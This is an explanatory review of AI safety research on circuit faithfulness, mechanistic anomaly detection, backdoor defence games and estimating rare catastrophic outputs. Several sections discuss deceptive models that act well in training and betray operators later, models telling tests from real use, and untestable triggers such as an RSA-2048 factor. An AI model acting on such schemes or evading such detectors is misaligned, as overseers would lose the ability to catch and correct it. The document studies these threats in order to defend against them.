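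Giving errors half the total weight during the search increased the share of errors that ACDC's circuits reproduced, from 9.3% to 37.0%. But agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Because errors are rare, overall agreement also fell, from about 98% to 91%, so anyone who judged the circuits by average agreement would have rejected the change.

A larger circuit can help, but the required size grows quickly even when the target is average faithfulness. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), the circuit for an ordinarily trained model needed 4,000 connections to reach 90% faithfulness on IOI and 16,000 to reach 95%.

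### Noise or a different mechanism

A circuit can fail on an input because of noise. It leaves out many small contributions that usually cancel out, but occasionally they don't, and this changes a close decision. The network may instead be using a mechanism on that input that the circuit doesn't contain. This is more worrying, because the missing mechanism could produce behaviour that the explanation gives us no reason to expect.

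In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a neuron in an image network detects curves and feeds a later curve detector. A heuristic explanation depends on the presumption that no "anti-curve detector" elsewhere cancels the first neuron's signal. If one exists but is active only on very rare images, the explanation can still be accurate on average, and that accuracy gives no reason to look for the anti-curve detector.

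Telling which cause is at work requires testing a group of inputs, not just a single bad one. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that two very different functions can agree at one point, and that adding correct components can make the agreement at that point worse.

If noise causes the failures, they should occur mostly in close decisions. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the model's errors with correct answers it chose by a similar margin. For a Llama model on school science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections preserved 80.0% of all correct answers, but only 46.7% of the close ones. It reproduced 54.9% of the errors, so noise could account for the whole gap between errors and correct answers. On IOI, a gap remained for every circuit they tested.

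They then searched for the missing parts of the published IOI circuit. On fresh prompts, restoring 63 attention heads at particular positions raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind raised the share of reproduced errors to between 17% and 41%, and shifting the circuit's output towards the giver's name raised it to 20%. The improvement is therefore unlikely to have come only from having a larger circuit or from guessing the wrong name more often.

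The restored heads also carry information about the object. Replacing the object-derived information in these heads with that from a version of the prompt about a snack corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. This fits the earlier suspicion that something outside the circuit responds to the object, but it doesn't show that romance is involved.

Finding two different circuits does not establish that a model uses two mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. Circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but so did circuits from repeated extractions with words of the same frequency. Connections found only with common words also helped with rare ones, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, a shared core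 recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

One circuit can also contain two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found one circuit for addition and another for remembering which object is in which box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of $-0.17$ on the box task, and the box circuit had 0.12 on addition. A single circuit extracted from a mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Its average faithfulness is fairly high, but you can't tell from that average that the circuit combines two largely separate mechanisms.

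Rai and colleagues also tested circuits across different versions of the same task, such as IOI with two people and with three. They counted a failure only if the loss of faithfulness was larger than chance variation in the test prompts could explain. Of 136 pairs of versions, there were 43 in which each circuit worked on the other version, 86 in which only one did, and 7 in which neither did. Those 7 pairs are the best evidence for different mechanisms, because when only one circuit works on the other version, one mechanism may include the other.

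Together these methods suggest a test: collect the inputs on which an explanation fails, look for something they have in common, and generate new inputs that share it. If the failures are noise, they should occur mostly where the decision is close, and repeating the extraction should change which inputs the explanation fails on. If a different mechanism is responsible, the explanation should also fail on the new inputs, even when the decision isn't close, and restoring particular missing components should fix the failures far better than restoring random ones.

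But the test has to start from examples of failure. Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts to find the circuit for each version of a task. If a mechanism is active on one input in a million, collecting 600 examples by random sampling would take about 600 million inputs, and someone would still have to recognise the examples.

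## Flagging anomalies with an explanation of typical behaviour

Mechanistic anomaly detection starts from examples of success and flags any new input on which the output looks good for a different reason. It uses successes because a test based on examples of failure cannot find a failure that nobody has seen.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the idea with the example of a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report the information it holds internally.) Cameras film the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner uses these predictions to choose a security plan. Under some plans the cameras will show a diamond because it is still there, and under others because a thief has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the cameras. The predicted images look the same in both cases.

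### From trusted cases to a verdict

The owner begins by collecting trusted cases, in which the model predicts a diamond on camera and the diamond really stays in the vault.

The next step is to explain why the model predicts a diamond in these cases. The explanation has to be about the weights, so it isn't enough to say that the model was trained to match reality, where diamonds tend to stay put. For example, the model might represent the diamond as a stable arrangement of atoms and calculate the light it reflects, so the image stays the same from one frame to the next.

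Finally, for each new input on which the model predicts a diamond, an algorithm checks whether this explanation still accounts for the prediction. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. The image doesn't change but the arrangement of atoms does, so the explanation no longer applies. ARC argues that the explanation fails even if the replica matches the diamond atom for atom. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances don't move them, whereas here someone made a large disturbance and then carefully restored the arrangement.

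The check can also use an estimator $G$ of the kind described earlier. Let $L(x)$ be the model's loss on input $x$, which is low when the output looks good. An explanation $\Pi$ of the model's success on the trusted distribution $D$ should make

$$G\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[L(x)]\,\big|\,\Pi\big)$$

low. For a new input $x^*$ with a low loss, one then computes $G(L(x^*)\,|\,\Pi)$, the loss to expect if only the mechanisms in $\Pi$ were at work. If this is high, something outside $\Pi$ made the output look good, and the detector flags $x^*$.

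Ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual inputs. A mechanistic detector should flag any input that the model handles in an unusual way, even if the input itself is ordinary, and pass strange inputs that the model handles as usual. ARC suggests a small test in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. In every trusted case, two sensors fire 200 steps apart because the same moving pattern, called a glider, passes one and then the other. The detector should flag a case in which two separate gliders hit the sensors 200 steps apart.

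### Why low average error is not enough

An average-case explanation is arguably enough for this procedure, because it only has to describe normal behaviour. If the explanation leaves out a rare mechanism, it won't account for the outputs that mechanism produces, and the detector will flag them. The omissions that made explanations untrustworthy in the previous section would then be an advantage.

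Flagging anomalies this way would work if the explanation behaved like an errorless heuristic, with "not covered" in place of "don't know". Such an explanation might fail to cover some normal inputs, but it would never cover a bad one. Low average error doesn't guarantee this. For example, the explanation "this model always predicts a diamond" holds in every trusted case, so its average error is zero. But the model also predicts a diamond when a thief has tampered with the cameras, so the explanation covers that case too and the detector doesn't flag it. This explanation is an error-prone heuristic, like the program that prints "unsatisfiable" for every random formula.

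The detector can raise a false alarm on a normal input or miss a bad one. We can estimate the false alarm rate from trusted data. If no normal input is more than ten times as likely in use as in the trusted data, then by the domination argument the false alarm rate in use is at most ten times as high. But we can't estimate the miss rate this way, because the trusted data contain no bad inputs. The domination argument can't bound the miss rate either, because no domination factor exists for inputs that have probability zero in the trusted data.

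The procedure therefore needs an explanation that visibly fails whenever a different mechanism produces the output, which is a worst-case requirement over mechanisms. Requiring the explanation to derive the prediction from the weights rules out "this model always predicts a diamond", which derives nothing. But this requirement may not rule out "the model works out what signal each camera will send, and predicts the matching image", which could be a correct account of the weights and also covers tampering.

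### Explanations that are too broad or too narrow

ARC proposes a safeguard against explanations that cover too much. In the simplest case, the explanation is a list of separate reasons why the diamond appears on camera, and reason $k$ has probability $p_k$ on the trusted data. The owner doesn't know which reasons are bad, but has prepared the data carefully enough to believe that all the bad ones together make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total. A set $S$ of reasons is then "plausibly good" if

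$$\sum_{k\in S} p_k \ge (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k.$$

The detector flags a new input if at least one plausibly good set fails to account for it.

Suppose that nobody tries to steal the diamond in 95% of cases, a guard stops a thief in 4.99%, and a thief tampers with the cameras in the remaining 0.01%. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1%. A set that leaves out tampering still explains 99.99% of cases, so the detector flags any input that only tampering accounts for. A set that leaves out the guard explains only 95.01%, so every plausibly good set includes the guard, and the detector doesn't flag inputs where the guard stops a thief. Because the detector tries leaving out tampering, it doesn't depend on the explanation happening to omit it.

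The detector in effect flags every reason rarer than $\varepsilon$, which can go wrong even on familiar inputs. In ARC's example, $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and the diamond appears on camera for a billion equally common reasons. Each reason is rare enough to leave out, so the detector flags everything. The same happens if the algorithm can divide reasons without limit, because it can make an exception for any single input. ARC says that choosing a set of reasons has to be more like dropping terms from a sum.

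New but harmless reasons are a more serious problem. If the trusted data contains no attempted robberies and the AI system then stops a thief with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. Matolcsi imagines a thief who attacks with a swarm of nanobots and an AI system that shoots them down with its own. He finds it hard to believe that any detector would count this as the usual reason while still flagging tampering. He suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill could set off an alarm, whereas his former colleagues at ARC expected false alarms only in more outlandish cases.

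A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help. The camera and the plate agree because the diamond is in place, whether nobody tries to steal it or a clever defence stops the thief. A thief who tampers with both has to make them agree by separate means. ARC therefore suggests looking for the earliest point where the causes of the two readings meet. An explanation of why the readings agree on the trusted data has to go through "the diamond is safe". That explanation still holds for the clever defence but not for tampering. ARC has put the idea aside until it better understands how explanations work.

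Matolcsi describes a related proposal to remove parts of the AI system's plan and check whether the predicted readings are still consistent with each other. Carrying out only half of an honest plan to defend the diamond might lose it, but all the cameras would then show an empty vault. Carrying out only half of a tampering plan might leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing none.

Matolcsi objects that the AI system could hire people to do all the tampering, so that if parts of its own plan were removed, the whole scheme would either succeed or fail. An honest system that protects the cameras from a tampering thief would look guilty, because carrying out only half of its defence would let the thief tamper with half the cameras. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution yet. Trying every subset of a 50-step plan would also take about $10^{15}$ checks, though Matolcsi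 expects that a better search could avoid this.

Missing an anomaly matters most when a model behaves well in training only so that it can act against its operators later. ARC hopes to detect the change because different things drive the model's answers before and after it. In training, the answers vary with what the model believes, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. Later, they vary with its strategy. Matolcsi replies that such a model may act throughout for the same reason, to gain power in the long run. An explanation based on that motive covers the betrayal as well as the good behaviour, so it would not flag the betrayal. A narrower explanation would flag it but cause more false alarms. Both explanations can be equally accurate on the training data, so average accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

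### A billion inputs and ten bad ones

A detector that catches every bad input can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model handles a billion inputs, ten of which are bad, and the detector flags all ten along with one in 10,000 of the others. It then raises about 100,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking them all would take over 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person.

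For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100 million. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 million trusted inputs with no false alarms. Someone would have to be confident that the model handled all these inputs normally, which is harder to check than whether its outputs were correct.

The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. A slower, trusted system can take over for one input in 10,000 with little overall delay, but 100,000 false alarms make a model useless if each one shuts it down. If a model acts against its operators, ARC suggests shutting it down and retraining it on the flagged input, but warns that this may not be enough when even a temporary shutdown is catastrophic or nobody can judge the flagged case.

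Flagging an input only when two detectors both flag it would produce far fewer false alarms than using one detector, if their errors were independent. If each had a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, both would flag only about ten harmless inputs in a billion. But a harmless novelty that triggers one detector may well trigger the other.

### The backdoor game

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a trigger. ARC proposed backdoors as a test for anomaly detection because the normal and abnormal mechanisms are known. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns the test into a game between an attacker and a defender. The game uses a fixed class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that take $n$ bits and return 0 or 1.

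1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $D$ over inputs and a function $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$.
2. A random draw from $D$ determines the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a function $f^*$ in $\mathcal{F}$ that differs from $f$ on $x^*$ but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[f^*(x)\ne f(x)]\le\varepsilon, \qquad f^*(x^*)\ne f(x^*).$$

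4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and has to say which of the two it is.

The defender can win half the time by guessing. A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method lets the defender win with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

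The order of the first three steps is essential. Suppose the attacker knew the trigger before choosing $f$, and that $\mathcal{F}$ contains the functions that return 1 on exactly one input. The attacker could then remove an existing exception at the trigger instead of adding a new one, by letting $f$ return 1 only on $x^*$ and $f^*$ return 1 only on some other random input. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would see a function that returns 1 at one random place, together with an unrelated random input, so no method could beat guessing.

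The guarantee is worst-case over $D$, $f$ and $f^*$ but average-case over triggers, because it assumes the trigger is random. The defender faces a trigger only half the time, so a method with 99% confidence may miss the backdoor for up to 2% of triggers. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick one that the method misses. The method may also raise false alarms on up to 2% of normal inputs.

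With unlimited computing time, the answer depends on the VC dimension of $\mathcal{F}$, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in $\mathcal{F}$ produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, the rules "return 1 if $x$ is at least $t$" have VC dimension 1, because none of them returns 1 on a small number and 0 on a larger one. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

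$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\Big),$$

where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. The defender can therefore be nearly certain to win exactly when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ helps the defender because it restricts what the attacker can change.

The defender wins by relearning the function. The defender takes a random sample of inputs with the given function's outputs, uses a learning algorithm to predict the output on the suspicious input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most predictions differ from the function's actual output, the defender reports a backdoor. Each sample must be small enough that it probably contains no input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, but large enough to learn from. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, samples of about 200,000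 inputs give a confidence of about 98.5%. A neural network's VC dimension is typically at least on the order of its number of weights, so with a billion weights the theorem is useful only against backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

Another method in the same paper averages the answers of many functions close to the given one. The method's expected error depends on the function, but the defender can estimate a bound on this error from the given function, even if that function has a backdoor. The defender could therefore act like an errorless heuristic and answer "don't know" when the bound is too large.

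The general learning algorithm takes exponential time. But if a class has a polynomial-time algorithm that learns a nearly correct rule from random examples, the defender can use that instead, so efficient learning implies efficient defence. The converse is false, at least when programs have access to a shared random function. For example, random functions that each have one special-cased input are too irregular to learn, but a defender who can read the function's description only has to check whether the input is the special case.

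Decision trees are a more natural example. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender just runs the tree on the given input and reports a backdoor if it takes too many tests to reach a leaf.

To see why this works, suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth $a$ in the original tree and depth $b$ in the altered one. At least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of inputs reach the same two leaves, and the trees disagree on all of them. Since the trees can disagree on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, $2^{-(a+b)}$ is at most $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 2^{-50}$, then $a+b$ is at least 50, so at least one of the leaves is at depth 25 or more. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches such a depth with probability at most $1{,}000\cdot 2^{-25}$, or about 0.00003. The trigger was random when the attacker chose the original tree, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the altered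 one.

This is a small example of mechanistic anomaly detection. The explanation of typical behaviour, that random inputs reach shallow leaves, visibly fails on the trigger. A similar method for formulas would flag any input that gives some gate a rare combination of values, but Thomas Read found a formula on which this method fails. The formula differs from a simpler one on a single input, yet each of its gates receives each possible combination of values on at least one in eight random inputs. Describing the gates separately therefore gives an explanation that is too broad, and the rare event shows up only after the formula is rewritten.

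Under standard cryptographic assumptions, polynomial-size circuits can contain undetectable backdoors, and no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the trigger. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender who also had secret information from the construction could easily detect the trigger. They want versions of the game that give the defender more information about how the function was made, which fits ARC's plan to build explanations during training.

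They also point out where the analogy with a deceptive model fails. Such a model doesn't need a strategy that works for a random trigger, since its bad behaviour comes from its architecture and training data. Relearning the function is also less reassuring when a similar learning process produced the deception. A mechanistic defence might transfer better if it could detect how the model determines whether it is in training, but there are very few examples of mechanistic defences, one of which is for decision trees.

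### Experiments on language and image models

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests detectors on models deliberately trained to behave abnormally. Each model answers correctly when the prompt mentions a name like Alice, and follows a faulty rule when the prompt mentions a name like Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to tell Alice-like prompts from Bob-like ones on hard questions with names they had not seen.

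The usual metric is the AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random abnormal input a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the average AUROC over detectors for four of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
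| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Among those that used only trusted data, the best averaged 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. Detectors that also used the unlabelled test inputs did better, reaching 0.936 and 0.791. Weak detection on Llama often went with a weakly learned quirk, but this doesn't explain the weak detection on the sentiment task, where the quirk was strong.

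The detectors did about as well on questions where the faulty rule gives the right answer as on the rest. One standard detector measures how far the network's internal activations lie from their usual range. Its AUROC on Mistral was 0.828 on these questions and 0.790 on the others. The procedure is meant to detect when the network reaches the same answer for a different reason. However, the detectors may have responded partly to the names. When Johnston and colleagues replaced the original two names with 32, detection stayed the same or got worse on all but one task, and often got much worse.

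Harmless changes can interfere with anomaly detection. In one science task, over 99% of the correct answers happened to be "true" in the easy questions and "false" in the hard ones, which may be why the average AUROC on Mistral was only 0.524. Different detectors also tended to struggle on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the scores of two activation-based methods had a correlation of 0.97, which suggests that their errors are not independent and that combining them may help little. Methods that measured how much parts of the network affected the answer were less correlated, at 0.60, but simply combining them with activations didn't improve the results.

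Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got much better results without examining activations. Their method makes many small random changes to the weights and records how the losses on trusted inputs and on the new input rise and fall. If a model uses the same wing detector to recognise two aeroplanes, damaging it should affect both losses. The score for a new input $x$ is typically the average correlation with the trusted inputs $z_1,\ldots,z_m$:

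$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{Corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i;w),\,\ell(x,\hat y;w)\big),$$

where $w$ varies over the altered weights, $\ell$ is the loss and $\hat y$ is the model's original answer to $x$. A low score means that no shared mechanism is apparent, so the detector flags the input.

One of the language models tested gave an abnormal reply whenever a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer. On this model, the best activation-based detector had an AUROC of 0.761, compared with 0.982 for the new method. On another model, trained to make its activations look normal despite a backdoor, the figures were 0.910 and 1.000. That training targeted activation-based detectors, so the result doesn't show how well the new method would work against an attacker who had prepared for it.

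Keenan and colleagues rated defences for image models on a scale where a defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and one that removes a fully effective attack without otherwise hurting performance scores 1. When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, their best method that judged each input separately averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. When only 0.1% did, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Part of this drop may come from the rating itself, because a poorly learned backdoor leaves less to remove. The ratings are also somewhat inflated, because they use the detection threshold that gave the best result.

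Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must mostly use directions in weight space that barely affect normal behaviour, because otherwise it would damage the model's ordinary performance. This is plausible for a backdoor added to a skill the model has already learned, but less convincing for Matolcsi's schemer, which would use the same planning ability for good behaviour and for betrayal.

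A detector with a high AUROC can also miss most abnormal inputs when false alarms have to be rare. Suppose the scores of normal and abnormal inputs follow bell curves of equal width. At a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, a detector with an AUROC of 0.982 would catch about 23% of the abnormal inputs, and one with 0.852 about 1%. Keenan and colleagues give a 5% false-alarm rate as an example threshold, which would mean 50 million false alarms in a billion inputs. They suggest using their slower method to check inputs that a faster detector has already flagged.

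### Whether the hope can be made precise

Backdoor experiments have a clear right answer because someone trained the abnormal behaviour into the model. Safe distillation is ARC's attempt at a similarly clear version of the general problem. It involves a slow model known to be trustworthy and a fast model that has been trained to give the same answers but may be deceptive. An anomaly is any input on which the two would disagree, and the detector has to flag it without running the slow model.

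Matolcsi agrees that this settles what an anomaly is, but he doesn't see how it helps anyone find one. Suppose the slow model plays chess by searching every possible continuation and the fast one is a strong neural network. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of an exhaustive search. If the models can also search the web or consult people, an explanation of why they agree has to include facts about the outside world.

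ARC's researchers concede that every step of the plan could fail, but they reject the criticism that it is untestable. Researchers could look for a model that evidently distinguishes two mechanisms even though no explanation of the kind ARC wants distinguishes them. They could also try the algorithm, if they had a working one, on backdoors and small cases of sensor tampering.

No such algorithm exists yet. Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says he can't begin to say how the method would work, and he doubts that anyone else at ARC can spell it out. He thinks a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the designers did not intend), but he lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan.

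## Estimating the probability of rare catastrophic outputs

The goal of low probability estimation is a single number, so nobody has to decide which reasons for an output count as normal. A developer specifies a model $M$, a distribution $D$ over inputs and a test $C$ that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the task as efficiently estimating

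$$p = \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big],$$

even when $p$ is too small for random sampling. This is an average over inputs to one network.

### Probabilities too small to sample

If the probability $p$ of a catastrophic output is far below $1/N$, then $N$ random inputs will almost certainly produce no catastrophe. After 10,000 runs without one, $p$ could be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion, and telling these apart requires an estimate with a small relative error, not just a small absolute one.

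Knowing how a model works can make up for the missing samples. Suppose a model acts catastrophically only when three conditions hold at once, each with probability $10^{-6}$. A hundred million runs would show each condition about 100 times, enough to estimate its probability to within roughly 10%. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

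Seeing all three together would take around $10^{18}$ runs. The shortcut only works if someone already knows that the model checks for these three conditions, and an explanation would have to supply that knowledge. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* has a more extreme example, in which 20 features that are each active on 1% of inputs must all be active at once, giving an estimated probability of $10^{-40}$.

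These estimates depend heavily on the presumption of independence. If the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is $10^{-6}$, a trillion times the estimate.

Someone also has to build the test $C$, and ARC's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine each action. This system would get more time than the model it checks, could question that model, and would flag anything it didn't understand. If it caught only one in every 1,000 catastrophes, the estimate would be 1,000 times too low but still positive. But if a deceptive model knew of catastrophes the test could never catch, it could be dangerous while its measured probability of catastrophe stayed at zero.

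### When a small probability is enough

People will use a model on inputs that differ from the test distribution $D$. Let $D'$ be the distribution in use, and suppose that $D$ dominates it with factor $\lambda$, so that $D'(x)\le\lambda D(x)$ for every input $x$. As with Levin's reductions, the failure rate then grows by at most that factor:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D'}\big[C(M(x))=1\big] \le \lambda\,\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big].$$

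With a test probability of $10^{-9}$ and $\lambda = 10^4$, the probability in use is at most $10^{-5}$. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses $D'$ within the factor $\lambda$, so a small average protects against bad cases in this limited sense.

Whether $10^{-5}$ is small enough depends on how often people use the model. A million uses could bring ten catastrophes. To keep the chance of one or more catastrophes in a billion uses below 1%, with the same $\lambda$, the test probability would have to be about $10^{-15}$. Confirming that by sampling would take about $3\times10^{15}$ clean runs, so a method that could estimate such small probabilities would be very useful.

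The factor $\lambda$ can easily become very large for text. Suppose the test distribution draws each of 30 words independently, and people's prompts make every word of some catastrophic input twice as likely. The whole input is then $2^{30}$, or about a billion, times as likely, so a test probability of $10^{-9}$ guarantees nothing about the probability under people's prompts.

Wu and Hilton mention a distribution "wide enough" to give some probability to every input the model could meet in use. This makes $\lambda$ finite, but widening the distribution makes any particular realistic prompt less likely. Such a distribution also requires a very demanding definition of catastrophe, because otherwise a harmless model might trigger the test by accident on some strange input.

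### A trigger that nobody can test

ARC is especially interested in models that behave well only because they suspect they are being tested. Joe Needham and co-authors reported in 2025 that leading language models could often tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, though not yet as well as people.

Such a model will presumably sometimes mistake a test for real use. If this happens once in a trillion inputs, a red team (people who look for inputs that make a model misbehave) would probably never see it. ARC argues that a good estimator could still detect the model, because a harmless model has almost no chance of producing a complicated catastrophic plan by accident. The estimate could be off by a large factor and still distinguish the two models.

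But a model can avoid these mistakes if it misbehaves only on inputs that no tester can produce. In an example from Paul Christiano, a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Nobody is known to have factored it. The factors don't need to be stored in the model either, because it can check a proposed factor by division. Once somebody has enough computing power to factor the number, the model can misbehave.

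Each factor has 1,024 bits. A uniformly random string of that length is one of the two factors with probability

$$\frac{2}{2^{1024}} = 2^{-1023} \approx 10^{-308}.$$

Guessing only prime numbers improves this about 700-fold, which makes no practical difference. If the factors later turn up in one prompt in a million, $\lambda$ has to be around $10^{302}$. The inequality is still true, but it offers no reassurance unless someone can show that the test probability was well below $10^{-308}$.

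Even a perfect estimate would be hard to act on, since a risk of $10^{-308}$ is negligible next to every other way the model might fail. Training to reduce the total estimated risk would barely reduce this part of it. In a comment under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the first of Matolcsi's posts on the subject, an ARC researcher lists small estimates being "lost in the noise" among the objections that worry them most.

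ARC accepts that estimates on a fixed distribution won't catch every model of this kind. It hopes to understand the future inputs "as well as the AI system" does, but it hasn't worked out a method for this. For example, if the model predicts that someone will factor RSA-2048, the estimate should take that prediction into account.

### Searching for rare outputs or extrapolating to them

Wu and Hilton tested several estimators on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a harmless one, in which the model ranked one particular token (a word or part of a word) above the rest of its vocabulary of 48,262. They wrote eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, jumbled English words and capital letters after "He screamed:". Each distribution draws its variable tokens independently of one another.

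For each model and distribution, they measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could use roughly 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution $Q$, which makes the rare output more common, and corrects for the change. If $t$ is the target token,

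$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

Suppose the model outputs $t$ exactly when the input begins with a particular token, which has probability one in a million. If $Q$ puts that token first half the time, the model outputs $t$ in half the runs, and each of those runs counts as two millionths. The average over all runs is one in a million, which is the true probability of $t$.

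Wu and Hilton built two versions. ITGIS estimates how much each token would raise the target's score and adjusts the probabilities at each position separately, so it can miss targets that depend on a combination of tokens, such as one that appears only when the last two tokens match. MHIS takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs on which the target scores higher, so it can find such combinations.

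Activation extrapolation runs the model only on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from its internal values. The main version, QLD, splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. It can therefore pair the first part from any run with the second part from any other, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial samples. If both parts contribute equally to a rare output with probability $p$, QLD needs about $1/\sqrt p$ runs instead of $1/p$, or 10,000 instead of 100 million when $p=10^{-8}$. If only one part matters, pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. A simpler baseline, GLD, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target output's score and the highest score.

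They scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac pq - \ln\frac pq - 1.$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero would have infinite loss, so the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions. "Constant" gives every token the same best-fitting estimate, which is about the best that ordinary sampling could do.

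| Model | Constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

One of the two versions of importance sampling had the lowest loss in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. The exception was Spanish text on the one-layer model. QLD improved with a much larger budget, but its loss levelled off above that of importance sampling. Its main problem is therefore the presumption of independence, which more samples can't fix.

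QLD is the method closest to ARC's ideas, and *David Matolcsi's Shortform* calls the paper a negative but inconclusive result for ARC's agenda, which seems fair. ARC persists because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which may be impossible. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that the hash function SHA-256 maps to a given 256-bit output, so importance sampling would return zero, while treating the hash as random immediately gives $2^{-256}$.

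The outputs in these experiments are also very different from catastrophic ones. A developer worried about one particular token could block it, but dangerous behaviour would probably involve long outputs or a series of actions.

### Zero estimates and the cost of being wrong

The adjustment in Wu and Hilton's scoring requires true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reran the comparison without the adjustment, using a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. For the rarest tokens, both kinds of importance sampling often returned exactly zero. QLD avoided this but tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

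Their own method, GA-AMLS, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations and ranks them by how close the target token is to having the highest logit. It discards the lowest-ranked activations, copies the rest, perturbs the copies at random and repeats. If a tenth of the activations were kept in each round and the target token had the highest logit after nine rounds, the estimate would be $10^{-9}$.

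When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, GA-AMLS beat every other method on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD beat GA-AMLS when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because QLD tends to overestimate. Someone auditing a model for catastrophic risks might prefer that bias, but it could cause false alarms in other uses.

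A weakness of GA-AMLS is that some of the activations it draws from a fitted distribution may not correspond to any possible text. The reference probabilities are also imprecise for the rarest tokens. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a standard error of nearly 50%.

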